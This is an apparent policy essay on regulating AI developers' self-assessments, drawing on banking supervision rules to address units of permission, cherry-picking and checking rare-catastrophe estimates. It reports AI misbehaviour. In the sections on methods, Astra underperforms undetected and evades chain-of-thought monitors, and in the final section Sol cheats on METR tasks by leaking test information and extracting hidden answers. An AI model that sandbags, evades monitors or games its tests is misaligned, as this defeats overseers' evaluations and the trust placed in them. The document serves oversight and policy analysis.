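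This drawback doesn't defeat the case for entity-based regulation, because Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss which companies a law should cover and leave open what it should require of those companies. A regulator could cover whole companies, as they propose, and still grant permission in smaller units.

Bank supervisors approve the bank first and then its individual trading desks. The US aviation regulator also gives two separate approvals, one for an aircraft's design and then one for the manufacture of copies, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). For AI, a company-level approval could cover whatever affects every assessment, such as security, record-keeping and the independence of the people who check the results. A developer that falsified its tests would fail at this level and lose all its permissions, which seems right because the regulator would have no reason to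 trust its other findings.

### The model

Granting permission model by model seems natural because developers that follow the EU Code already decide separately for each model whether to develop, release and use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

But a model's boundaries are unclear. Developers often make models by fine-tuning or combining existing ones, so Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what counts as a new model. Requiring a new permission for every small change would make the system unworkable, but a looser definition could miss an important change. Even an unchanged model can become riskier if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

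Models also don't stay in use long enough to build a record. New models arrive weeks apart, so a regulator that waited for a year of results, as bank supervisors do, might give permission to a model that few people still used.

Failures can also spread between models, because developers often build several from the same base. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company used the Code's lighter treatment for similar models, a mistake in assessing the largest could affect all three.

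Finally, a model can be dangerous before its release, while its developer is using it internally. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code requires lighter evaluations at certain points early in a model's life and a full assessment before it goes on the market. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model. OpenAI also kept a significant number of internal Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security rules, because it had determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A permission that started at release would not cover this internal use, but one that started earlier would cover a model whose abilities were still changing.

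The model is more useful for limiting what each finding covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate specify the model version, its safety settings and how the developer deploys it. A material change to any of these would downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. Similarly, a regulator could trust a developer's biological assessments in general but accept each finding only for the version the developer tested.

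### The risk domain

Risk domains change much less often than models, and many obligations are already organised by domain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code also makes developers assign responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing risks. A regulator could go a little further and require developers to name a head of assessments for each domain.

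There is little direct evidence on whether a developer that is good at assessing cyber risk is also good at assessing biological risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors bring in separate specialists for security and biosafety, which implies that the skills differ. Security teams also get more direct feedback, because they can let a model attack a test network and see whether it gets in. A biology team can't let anyone build a weapon, so it has to use indirect evidence, like the expert ratings and crop-disease exercise in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1. A regulator can therefore infer fairly little about the quality of a developer's biological assessments from its good record on cyberattack.

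Security and biology assessments require some of the same skills. In any domain, the developer has to get the model to show its full ability, which may mean giving it better tools or more time. If the security team underestimated a model because it stopped the tests too early, the regulator should check whether the biology team did the same. If the cause was an unrealistic test network, the biological results are probably unaffected. The regulator would need to find the cause of a failure before deciding whether it should affect reliance on the developer's assessments in other domains.

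Granting permission separately for each risk domain works less well when one capability raises several risks at once. A model that can work for days without supervision may be better at breaking into networks, planning a biological attack and avoiding its developer's control. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that future bioweapons risks may be especially concerning partly because of models' ability to act independently. OpenAI's protections against harmful cyber actions by Astra cover both misuse by people and misalignment in the model, so the same hacking skill matters for two domains.

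A regulator could treat autonomy as a measurement that all the risk domains share. Suppose a developer's findings on cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control all assume that a model can complete tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. If a later test shows that it can complete forty-hour tasks, the developer would have to redo all three findings, even if each team did its work well.

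### The method

An assessment method can become unreliable for many developers at once, whereas a trading desk's failure in its tests is weak evidence about desks at other banks.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good example. Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful or deliberately doing badly on a test. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reveals enough about what the model is doing, a property called monitorability. Several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

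In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The results therefore don't show that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use. But a regulator relying on the method would have less reason to be reassured when it finds no problems. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

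Whether other developers should also lose permission to use the method depends on why monitorability fell. Their models may have the same problem if more capable models are generally better at controlling their written reasoning, but may not if the cause is particular to Astra.

The technology could also spread. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. AI safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until humans could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

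A regulator could keep a list of accepted methods and make each developer's permission refer to it. If new evidence undermined chain-of-thought monitoring, the regulator could suspend the method for everyone, then restore it for developers that showed their own models could still be monitored this way. New Zealand's central bank provides some precedent for acting on a whole method. When it withdrew ANZ's permission to use an operational-risk model, it was already planning to move every bank off such models.

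Suspending a method might suddenly leave several developers without enough evidence, much as the March 2020 crash caused exceptions at many banks at the same time. A method is also a poor unit for permission by itself, because no one person is responsible for it across the industry and developers may apply it with very different levels of skill.

### A grid of models, domains and methods

Suppose a developer has a large model and a small one. It assesses both for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, using automated tests, red-teaming and chain-of-thought monitoring. This gives 18 combinations of model, risk and method. A combination is open if the regulator accepts that method as evidence about that risk in that model.

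New research could then show that chain-of-thought monitoring is unreliable, or the regulator could find that the developer's biology team keeps misjudging its results.

| Model and risk domain | Automated tests | Red-teaming | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, biological weapons | closes if team fails | closes if team fails | closes in either case |
| Large, cyberattack | stays open | stays open | closes if method fails |
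| Large, loss of control | stays open | stays open | closes if method fails |
| Small, biological weapons | closes if team fails | closes if team fails | closes in either case |
| Small, cyberattack | stays open | stays open | closes if method fails |
| Small, loss of control | stays open | stays open | closes if method fails |

Either failure closes six cells. If both happen, ten close, because two of the cells are the same.

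The effect on the developer's obligations depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. Suppose the regulator requires two accepted methods for every finding, and for loss of control one of them must be chain-of-thought monitoring, since a model that hides its intentions might behave well in other tests. If chain-of-thought monitoring fails, the developer loses its permission covering loss-of-control risk. It keeps its permissions covering biological weapons and cyberattack risk, because it still has two accepted methods for each. If the biology team fails, the developer loses only its permission covering biological weapons risk.

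The number of cells that close depends on how widely the method fails. If monitoring fails only on the large model, as might happen when a new model is much better at controlling its written reasoning, three cells close. If five developers have identical grids and the method fails for all of them, 30 cells close across the industry, while the failure of one biology team still closes only six.

The grid makes the methods look more independent than they are. A developer may read the model's chain of thought during automated tests to check that the model is really trying. If the developer can no longer detect deliberate underperformance, its automated tests for biological weapons and cyberattack risks also become less reliable, so withdrawing permission only for monitoring would be too lenient. The regulator would therefore need a record of which methods depend on others.

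*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses thresholds based on developers' costs, models' performance and commercial use, recommends starting from the purpose of the regulation. Permission should be divided so that the regulator can stop relying on bad evidence and keep relying on the rest. The best unit for this is probably a single risk domain within one developer. The developer would first need company-level approval and would then have to use accepted methods in each domain. Each finding would apply only to the model version tested. This design is reasoned from the banking rules, and it would need a trial to show whether it works.

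### Would small units invite gaming and overload the regulator?

Any boundary on a permission gives a developer a chance to classify incidents or work in its own favour. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions, its developer could classify this as a cyberattack problem to protect its permission covering loss-of-control risks. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a similar danger in measuring a developer's computing use. If the rules count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated work and abandoned branches, a developer can keep much of its work away from oversight.

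The regulator can reduce this problem by defining the domains itself and using the same definitions for every developer. This would leave less room for gaming than the banking rules, which let each bank propose its own trading desks. An incident that fits two domains could count in both. A separate remedy would still be needed for developers that apply for permission only in the domains where self-assessment would lighten their duties.

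Workload is a more serious objection, especially if permission attaches to each model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Across four risk domains, 165 models would need 660 separate permissions. The forecast extrapolates from models released between 2017 and 2023. It includes some models that developers may never offer in the EU but leaves out versions that other companies have modified, so the real number could be lower or higher.

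Giving each developer a separate permission for each risk domain would require far fewer decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, which would mean 20 to 40 permissions across four domains. The regulator would still need to check findings about individual models, but it could concentrate on the most powerful ones. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year with training runs within a factor of ten of the largest, which would mean about 60 findings a year.

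Even 60 careful reviews would be a lot for an office as small as the EU's. Outside auditors could do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that their lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a small sum for a company spending $1 billion a year on research. But there are too few qualified auditors. Approving methods centrally would save them some time, since they could examine a method once and then check only whether each developer was using it properly.

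Small units also create work for developers. Desk-by-desk permission is one reason so few banks now think internal models are worth the effort. An AI developer that had to document 18 cells separately might accept the default obligations instead.

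## How can a developer be stopped from self-assessing only where it helps?

If a regulator grants permission to self-assess separately for each risk domain, a developer can apply only where it expects its own findings to reduce its obligations, and accept the default obligations everywhere else. Its total obligations then fall even if all its findings are accurate. Banks can do the same with trading desks and loans. Their regulators call this cherry-picking and have several rules against it.

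### How accurate models can still cut the total

Suppose a bank has five trading desks that each need 100 of capital. The bank's model correctly gives 100 for every desk. The regulator's formula is right on average, but too high for some desks and too low for others.

| Desk | Model | Formula | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
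| D | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| E | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 460 |

If the bank uses either method for every desk, it needs 500 (ignoring any offsets between desks). If it uses the model only for A and B, it needs 460, which is 8% too little. The supervisor won't discover this by testing the model, because the model is fine.

The cruder the formula, the more the bank can save. When the formula's errors cancel out overall, a bank that always takes the lower figure saves half the total size of the errors. Here the errors are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30, which add up to 80, so the bank saves 40. If each error were twice as large, it would save 80. Default obligations for AI would probably be cruder than a bank formula, so developers could gain a lot from choosing between those obligations and self-assessment. Whether firms act on this incentive is an empirical question.

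### The rules for trading desks

The Basel Committee requires a bank to state in writing which desks it wants to include, which it wants to leave out, and why. A lower standardised charge is not an acceptable reason to leave out a desk, so the bank in the example can't exclude D and E on that basis.

A ban on a motive is hard to enforce because the bank could give a different reason, such as having too little price data for desk E. If it has never modelled that desk, the supervisor has no modelled charge to compare with the formula's. But the supervisor can check a written reason. If the bank relies on equally thin data for desk A, its explanation looks weak.

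If a bank leaves a desk out when the supervisor approves its models, it must also wait at least a year before using them for that desk. Otherwise, the bank could leave the desk out while the formula gave the lower figure and add it as soon as the model did.

Finally, at least 10% of the bank's total capital requirement for market risk must come from desks that pass the backtesting and attribution tests. The bank checks this every quarter, and if the share falls below 10%, the bank can't use models for any desk. This rule mainly prevents token use of models and does little against cherry-picking. In the example, desks A and B account for 200 of the 460, or 43%, so the bank passes easily.

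Under the 10% rule, a bank can also lose the use of its model on other desks because one desk failed. Some banks might have little room above the 10% minimum. ISDA found that banks keeping models planned to use them for as little as 15% of their trading books, although the 10% rule uses a different measure.

### The rules for loans and insurance

For credit risk, the unit is larger. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that models some of its home loans, for example, should eventually model all of them. It can do this in stages under a plan agreed with its supervisor, but it must base the plan on what is practical, not on which method gives the lower capital requirement. While the bank is extending its models, supervisors also deny it any capital savings from moving loans between subsidiaries that use different methods.

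The bank can leave out small, low-risk groups of loans if the supervisor agrees. The standardised approach then applies to those loans, and the supervisor decides whether the bank should hold more capital than that approach requires. Once the bank has adopted models for a class of loans, it can return to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances, such as selling a large part of that business. The CBB, Bahrain's central bank, has a stricter rule for market risk. A bank with an approved model can't return to the standardised approach unless the CBB withdraws its approval.

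These credit rules apply within a class of loans, so a bank can still model its home loans and not its loans to companies. EU banks can ask for "permanent partial use", which keeps some loans on the standardised approach indefinitely. According to *IRBA for Everyone*, by the consultancy d-fine, banks used to have to justify such exceptions, but the EU's latest capital rules let them choose much more freely between classes. d-fine, which sells modelling projects, recommends that banks concentrate on classes that suit models well and offer large capital savings. This is close to what the bank in the example did, and it is now lawful. The EU may have had good reasons for the change, since a small bank that had to model everything might not model anything.

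Insurers have a similar choice under Solvency II, the EU's insurance law. An insurer can use its own model, called a partial internal model, for some risks or business units and the standard formula for the rest. It must justify the model's limited scope and show that the combined result reflects its risks better than the standard formula alone would. The supervisor can also ask for a realistic plan to extend the model. Requiring a result that reflects the risks better is more useful than banning certain motives, because the supervisor can judge the result without working out the insurer's motives.

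### Which risks developers track

AI developers already choose which risks to track in their own frameworks, and their choices differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary safety policy, tracks three domains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and California's SB 53, covers four. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts some of its domains under misuse and the rest under AI research and misalignment.

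| Risk | OpenAI, voluntary policy | OpenAI, legal document | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Covered, but threat models unfinished | Covered |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not included | Covered, but without risk tiers | Covered |
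| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Covered under loss of control | Covered |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Partly, mostly under research | Covered, mostly with provisional tiers | Covered |

OpenAI used to track persuasion as well, but removed it from its voluntary policy in April 2025. At the same time, it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. It also split up its model autonomy category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked domain and making long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research topics.

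OpenAI explained the changes using five criteria. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. By severe, OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

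The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research topic. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

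Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, with a new set of evaluations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The list had also changed since 2024, when its main domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

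None of this shows that OpenAI dropped persuasion for convenience. Its reasons are at least coherent, and careful companies could disagree about whether persuasion can cause a catastrophe. But the criteria gave OpenAI a lot of freedom. Its legal document uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that sets its own bar can remove a domain without finding that its models are safe there. And because one criterion is that a risk must be measurable, a company may first remove the risks it understands least.

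### Choosing tests and effort

A developer can also cherry-pick within a domain by choosing which tests count. Suppose a model is exactly at a danger threshold and the developer has five equally good tests, each with an independent 50% chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the developer runs all five before choosing which one to rely on, there is a 97% chance that at least one will put the model below the threshold.

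Under its policy, OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would indicate danger. If a model stays below those scores, an internal safety group may decide that no further work is needed or ask for deeper evidence, such as expert red-teaming. Setting the scores beforehand is a real protection, but OpenAI still chooses the tests, the scores and when to seek deeper evidence.

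Banks with several systems for rating borrowers face a similar temptation. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires them to document why they assign a borrower to a particular system, and forbids "cherry-picking by choice of rating system". A regulator could likewise require a developer to register its tests before running them and then report every result. The developer could still replace a poor test, as Anthropic plans to do with one of its biology tests, but it would have to explain why before it saw the next model's score.

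It is harder to stop a developer from choosing how much effort to put into a test. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, can involve better tools, more attempts or removing the model's tendency to refuse. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 10% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once, so the developer could report the opposite finding from the same model and test.

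OpenAI's testing policy is fairly demanding. Testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available supporting software. OpenAI also treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. A regulator could turn commitments like these into conditions of permission, with a minimum number of attempts and a standard set of tools. The regulator would also need records of the test runs, since the final score doesn't show how hard the testers tried.

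### Which defences carry over

Written nomination is the easiest banking rule to copy. A developer would list every risk domain, say where it wanted permission to self-assess, and explain why it had left out the rest. OpenAI's published reasons for dropping persuasion show that this is feasible, and they gave critics something specific to dispute. A regulator could then ask, as under Solvency II, whether the combined obligations fit the developer's actual risks better than the default ones, without having to prove a bad motive.

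A one-year wait is harder to justify. Developers release new models so often that the wait would burden them much more than it would a bank. It could also delay the use of a good method. If a developer left manipulation out of its self-assessment because it had no useful test, and then built one three months later, the regulator would want the results.

Limiting a developer's ability to give up its permission to self-assess may be more valuable. Suppose a developer has permission to assess cyberattack risk itself, and its latest model performs so well on hacking tests that the developer's own framework requires stricter safeguards than the default obligations do. Without a rule like Bahrain's, the developer could give up the permission and follow the less strict default obligations instead.

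The regulator would also need to control changes to the domains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its voluntary policy after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattack, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. A regulator relying on OpenAI's policy would need to approve the new version before OpenAI applied it, as bank supervisors do with internal models, even though the rewrite may well make the policy stricter.

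The 10% minimum can't be applied directly to AI developers. Banks measure all their market risk in money, so they can work out what share comes from modelled desks, but nobody can say what percentage of a developer's total risk comes from biological weapons. A list of compulsory domains makes more sense. The EU Code already has one for assessment, though not for granting permission.

The list has had some effect. OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its legal document after dropping persuasion from its voluntary policy. But it described its approach as exploratory, set no risk tiers, and argued that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. So a compulsory list can get a domain into the document without producing much of an assessment. A regulator would also have to set a minimum standard of evidence for each domain.

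Default obligations for any domain a developer leaves out of its self-assessment are probably the most important defence. Without them, a developer has a strong reason to leave out its worst domain. A bank that leaves a trading desk out of its internal models still has to hold capital for it under the standardised approach. By contrast, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy, no regulator's list of duties took its place.

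Even then, the default obligations could be too light for a particular model, just as the formula was too low for desk E. A developer might have private evidence of this and stay quiet, so it should have to disclose any such evidence, including for domains where it holds no permission. The regulator could then add to the default obligations, as bank supervisors can for the small groups of loans that a bank leaves out of its models.

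### When a developer has no method

Sometimes a developer leaves out a domain because it doesn't know how to assess it. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, which is a plausible reason unrelated to lightening its duties. It also says it is at an early stage in assessing manipulation.

A regulator could test such a claim by comparing developers. If Google DeepMind has evaluations for manipulation, the regulator can ask why OpenAI doesn't use something similar. But an existing test may not be much good. Anthropic's manipulation test on Mythos 5.1, for example, was inconclusive. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it would rather have no test than a misleading one.

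The comparison with banking is weaker here. The supervisor's formula still gives a rough estimate of a desk's risk when the bank has no model for it. But if no developer can measure manipulation, the regulator probably can't either, and has to set the default obligations without knowing whether they are too heavy or too light.

Bank rules still offer some help for firms with poor evidence. The Basel Committee requires a bank with limited data to make more conservative estimates. A bank that doesn't meet all the requirements for credit models must either agree a plan to fix the problem or show that the problem is immaterial, and it may have to hold more capital in the meantime. A developer without a method could similarly accept the default obligations and agree a plan with a deadline for developing one, perhaps together with other developers.

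The regulator would have to be just as strict with developers that claimed to have a method. Otherwise, a company that admitted it couldn't measure manipulation would get the default obligations, while a competitor with a bad test and a low score would get lighter ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but a regulator that accepted weak tests would penalise that honesty.

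## How can an assessment be checked when the catastrophe has never happened?

To reject weak tests, a regulator has to know which ones are weak. Bank supervisors can compare a trading model's forecasts with a year of daily results. But an AI developer's most serious forecasts concern events such as a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that a model helped to design, which have no past cases to compare against. If one developer puts the yearly risk at one in a million and another puts it at one in fifty, both will look right in most years.

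### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials, and it never happens. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the rule of three. So small trials prove very little. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident only that the true rate of hearing damage with the treatment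 is below 31%. If 30 novices tried to complete a step in making a weapon with a model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

For catastrophes, a natural unit is the model-year, meaning one model in use for one year. It takes about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. With 20 frontier models in use at any time, that would take 150 years. The standard is also lenient, because if each of those 20 models had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 18%.

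The evidence is even weaker than this, because model-years aren't independent or alike. Several models may be built on the same base model and share its flaws, and a safe year for an old model is poor evidence that a more capable successor is safe. The rule also works only if someone would notice the event. According to the medical guide, researchers who find no harm should ask how thoroughly they looked and for how long. Everyone would notice an engineered pandemic, but they might not notice that a model had played a part in it.

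In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem in software whose failure could kill people. A commonly quoted standard for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

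They asked what an observer with no prior view of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. An assessor can claim more than the testing supports only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

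A good track record isn't enough evidence that the next release will be safe. If a developer has used the same process n times and succeeded every time, an observer who started with no view should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases that is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next one is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The EU Code's lighter treatment for similar models depends on judging that similarity.

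Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. So a developer that retrains its model after a bad test result can't carry over all its confidence from earlier tests.

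By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that marks the results. They said they had set no fixed limit on what can be proved, since that depends on the system and the evidence. If the evidence falls short, they thought the authorities could keep the system out of use, accept limited confidence in it, or set a less strict requirement and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

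### How bank regulators manage without a backtest

Some banking risks are also too rare to backtest. Trading desks need a separate model for default risk, which must estimate the loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Even a decade without exceeding that loss would be almost no evidence that the estimate is right. The Basel Committee accepts that reliable direct backtesting to this standard "will not be possible".

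An assessment of a catastrophe that has never happened has to be checked indirectly. In banking, the checks include stress tests, which calculate what a bank would lose in specified bad events, and sensitivity analysis, which shows how the answer changes when an assumption does. The tests must also cover events that have never happened. Supervisors and banks agree on the exact set of checks.

A developer could also do a sensitivity analysis. Suppose it believes that ten people a year will seriously try to make a biological weapon with its model, and that the model adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance of success. The added risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the model instead adds 1 in 500, the added risk is about 2% a year. The regulator can use the analysis to see which assumption affects the estimate most, but not to find that assumption's correct value.

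The Basel Committee also limits what a bank can assume. A bank must put every borrower's chance of defaulting in a year at 0.03% or more, even if the borrower has never defaulted. By the rule of three, it would take 10,000 company-years without a default to support a figure that low. Estimates of how defaults coincide must use at least ten years of data, including a period of stress, and the bank can't choose whichever correlation suits each portfolio. So supervisors can check many of the inputs, even though nobody can test the final figure.

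The Basel Committee has an eligibility test to deal with prices that rarely appear in the market. A bank can include a risk factor, such as the interest rate on one company's debt, in its main model only if it finds enough real prices for that factor. These must come from actual trades or firm offers, and the bank can count only one a day. It needs either 100 prices in the past year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period.

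If a factor fails, the bank has to hold capital against a separate stress scenario that is at least as cautious as the main model. If the bank can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss. The AI equivalent would be to assume that an AI model has a dangerous ability until the developer produces acceptable evidence that it doesn't.

The Basel Committee also generally excludes a factor if the bank sets the model's parameters by judgement. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold would have trouble meeting a similar standard, because it relied on weighing expert ratings and small exercises. Dividing risks more finely makes the problem worse. A bank that splits its bonds into narrow maturity bands gets a more precise model but has fewer prices in each band, and a regulator that gave separate permissions for many narrow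 biological risks would likewise have less evidence for each.

#### The end of operational-risk models

Bank regulators went furthest with operational risk, where they stopped accepting banks' own models. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* had allowed them, but the current version of its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* contains only a standardised approach.

The Basel Committee's 2016 consultation paper, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, gives the reasons. The Committee reviewed banks' models and found them inherently complex. Banks also built them so differently that nobody could compare the results, which made capital requirements vary more and weakened confidence in those requirements. According to PwC's *Operational risk*, a summary of the final rules, the financial crisis also showed that some firms held too little capital to cover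 operational losses, and that losses from causes such as misconduct and inadequate controls are difficult to model.

The UK regulator's reasoning is even closer to the AI case. According to the industry group ORX, the regulator sees operational losses as infrequent but very large, with little data, and so varied that one unlikely event is generally a poor guide to the next. This was part of the regulator's argument for not letting a bank's past losses change its capital requirement, even under the standardised approach.

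Regulators were less drastic with loans. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed banning internal models for some loans, such as those to financial institutions, because it thought banks couldn't estimate the models' inputs reliably enough. The final rules only limited the most advanced models for loans that rarely default, according to Davis Polk's *Basel Committee Finalizes Basel III Reforms* (2017).

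An AI catastrophe seems most like operational risk. It would probably involve misuse, human mistakes and failed controls, and developers would calculate its probability in ways that nobody could compare. If anything, banks had better evidence for their models, since they could at least learn from ordinary fraud and system failures. A regulator probably shouldn't treat a developer's low estimate of the probability of catastrophe as a reason to lighten that developer's obligations.

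But an AI regulator, unlike a bank supervisor, has no usable formula to fall back on, so it has a reason to keep using the parts of a self-assessment that someone can check.

### Claims that someone can check

A developer's conclusion about catastrophe usually depends on several smaller claims, some of which can turn out to be false without anyone getting hurt. The following checks are inferred from the banking rules, and no current law makes them conditions of a permission.

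| Check | What the developer records beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of test results | A range for the next model's score on each test | Scores fall outside the ranges too often, especially above them |
| Outside replication | Its finding, methods and scoring rules | Evaluators with the same access reach a different finding |
| Safeguard claims | The share of attacks that a safeguard will stop | More attacks succeed after release |
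| Near-misses | The kinds of incident it expects, and how often | Incidents it did not expect, or many more than it expected |

Forecasting test scores is the closest method to backtesting. If a developer gives 90% ranges for a model's scores on 50 tests before it finishes training the model, about five scores should fall outside their ranges. If 15 do, the developer is probably overconfident. The regulator would need to interpret the misses with some caution, because a single surprise in training could move many scores at once, just as one market crash gave many banks backtesting exceptions in March 2020.

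METR has done something similar with its own forecasts. After it evaluated GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate on their own. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model completes half the tasks that take a skilled person that long. This was in line with the trend.

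This checked the forecast of how fast ability was growing, but the check was lenient, because METR's range ran from 75 to 350 minutes and many results would have fitted the trend. It did not test METR's judgement that a model with that ability posed little risk.

### An outside evaluation with three answers

METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June that shows how hard replication can be. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and access to its raw chain of thought. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

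Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
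|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

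METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. The conclusion is plausible but only partly independent of OpenAI's evidence.

If a regulator set a permission's limit at 40 hours, about one working week, Sol would be under it on METR's usual scoring and over it on the other two. The regulator would therefore have to choose the scoring rule before anyone saw the results. In banking, a day with missing figures counts as an exception. By the same logic, a regulator could count cheating as success whenever a developer wants to show that its model is below a danger threshold.

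This would overstate the ability of a model that had copied an answer. It would also penalise developers for flaws in other people's tests, since METR believes that its own prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. But it would give developers a reason to train models that cheat less, and the alternative is to base lighter obligations on a score that may be more than 20 times too low.

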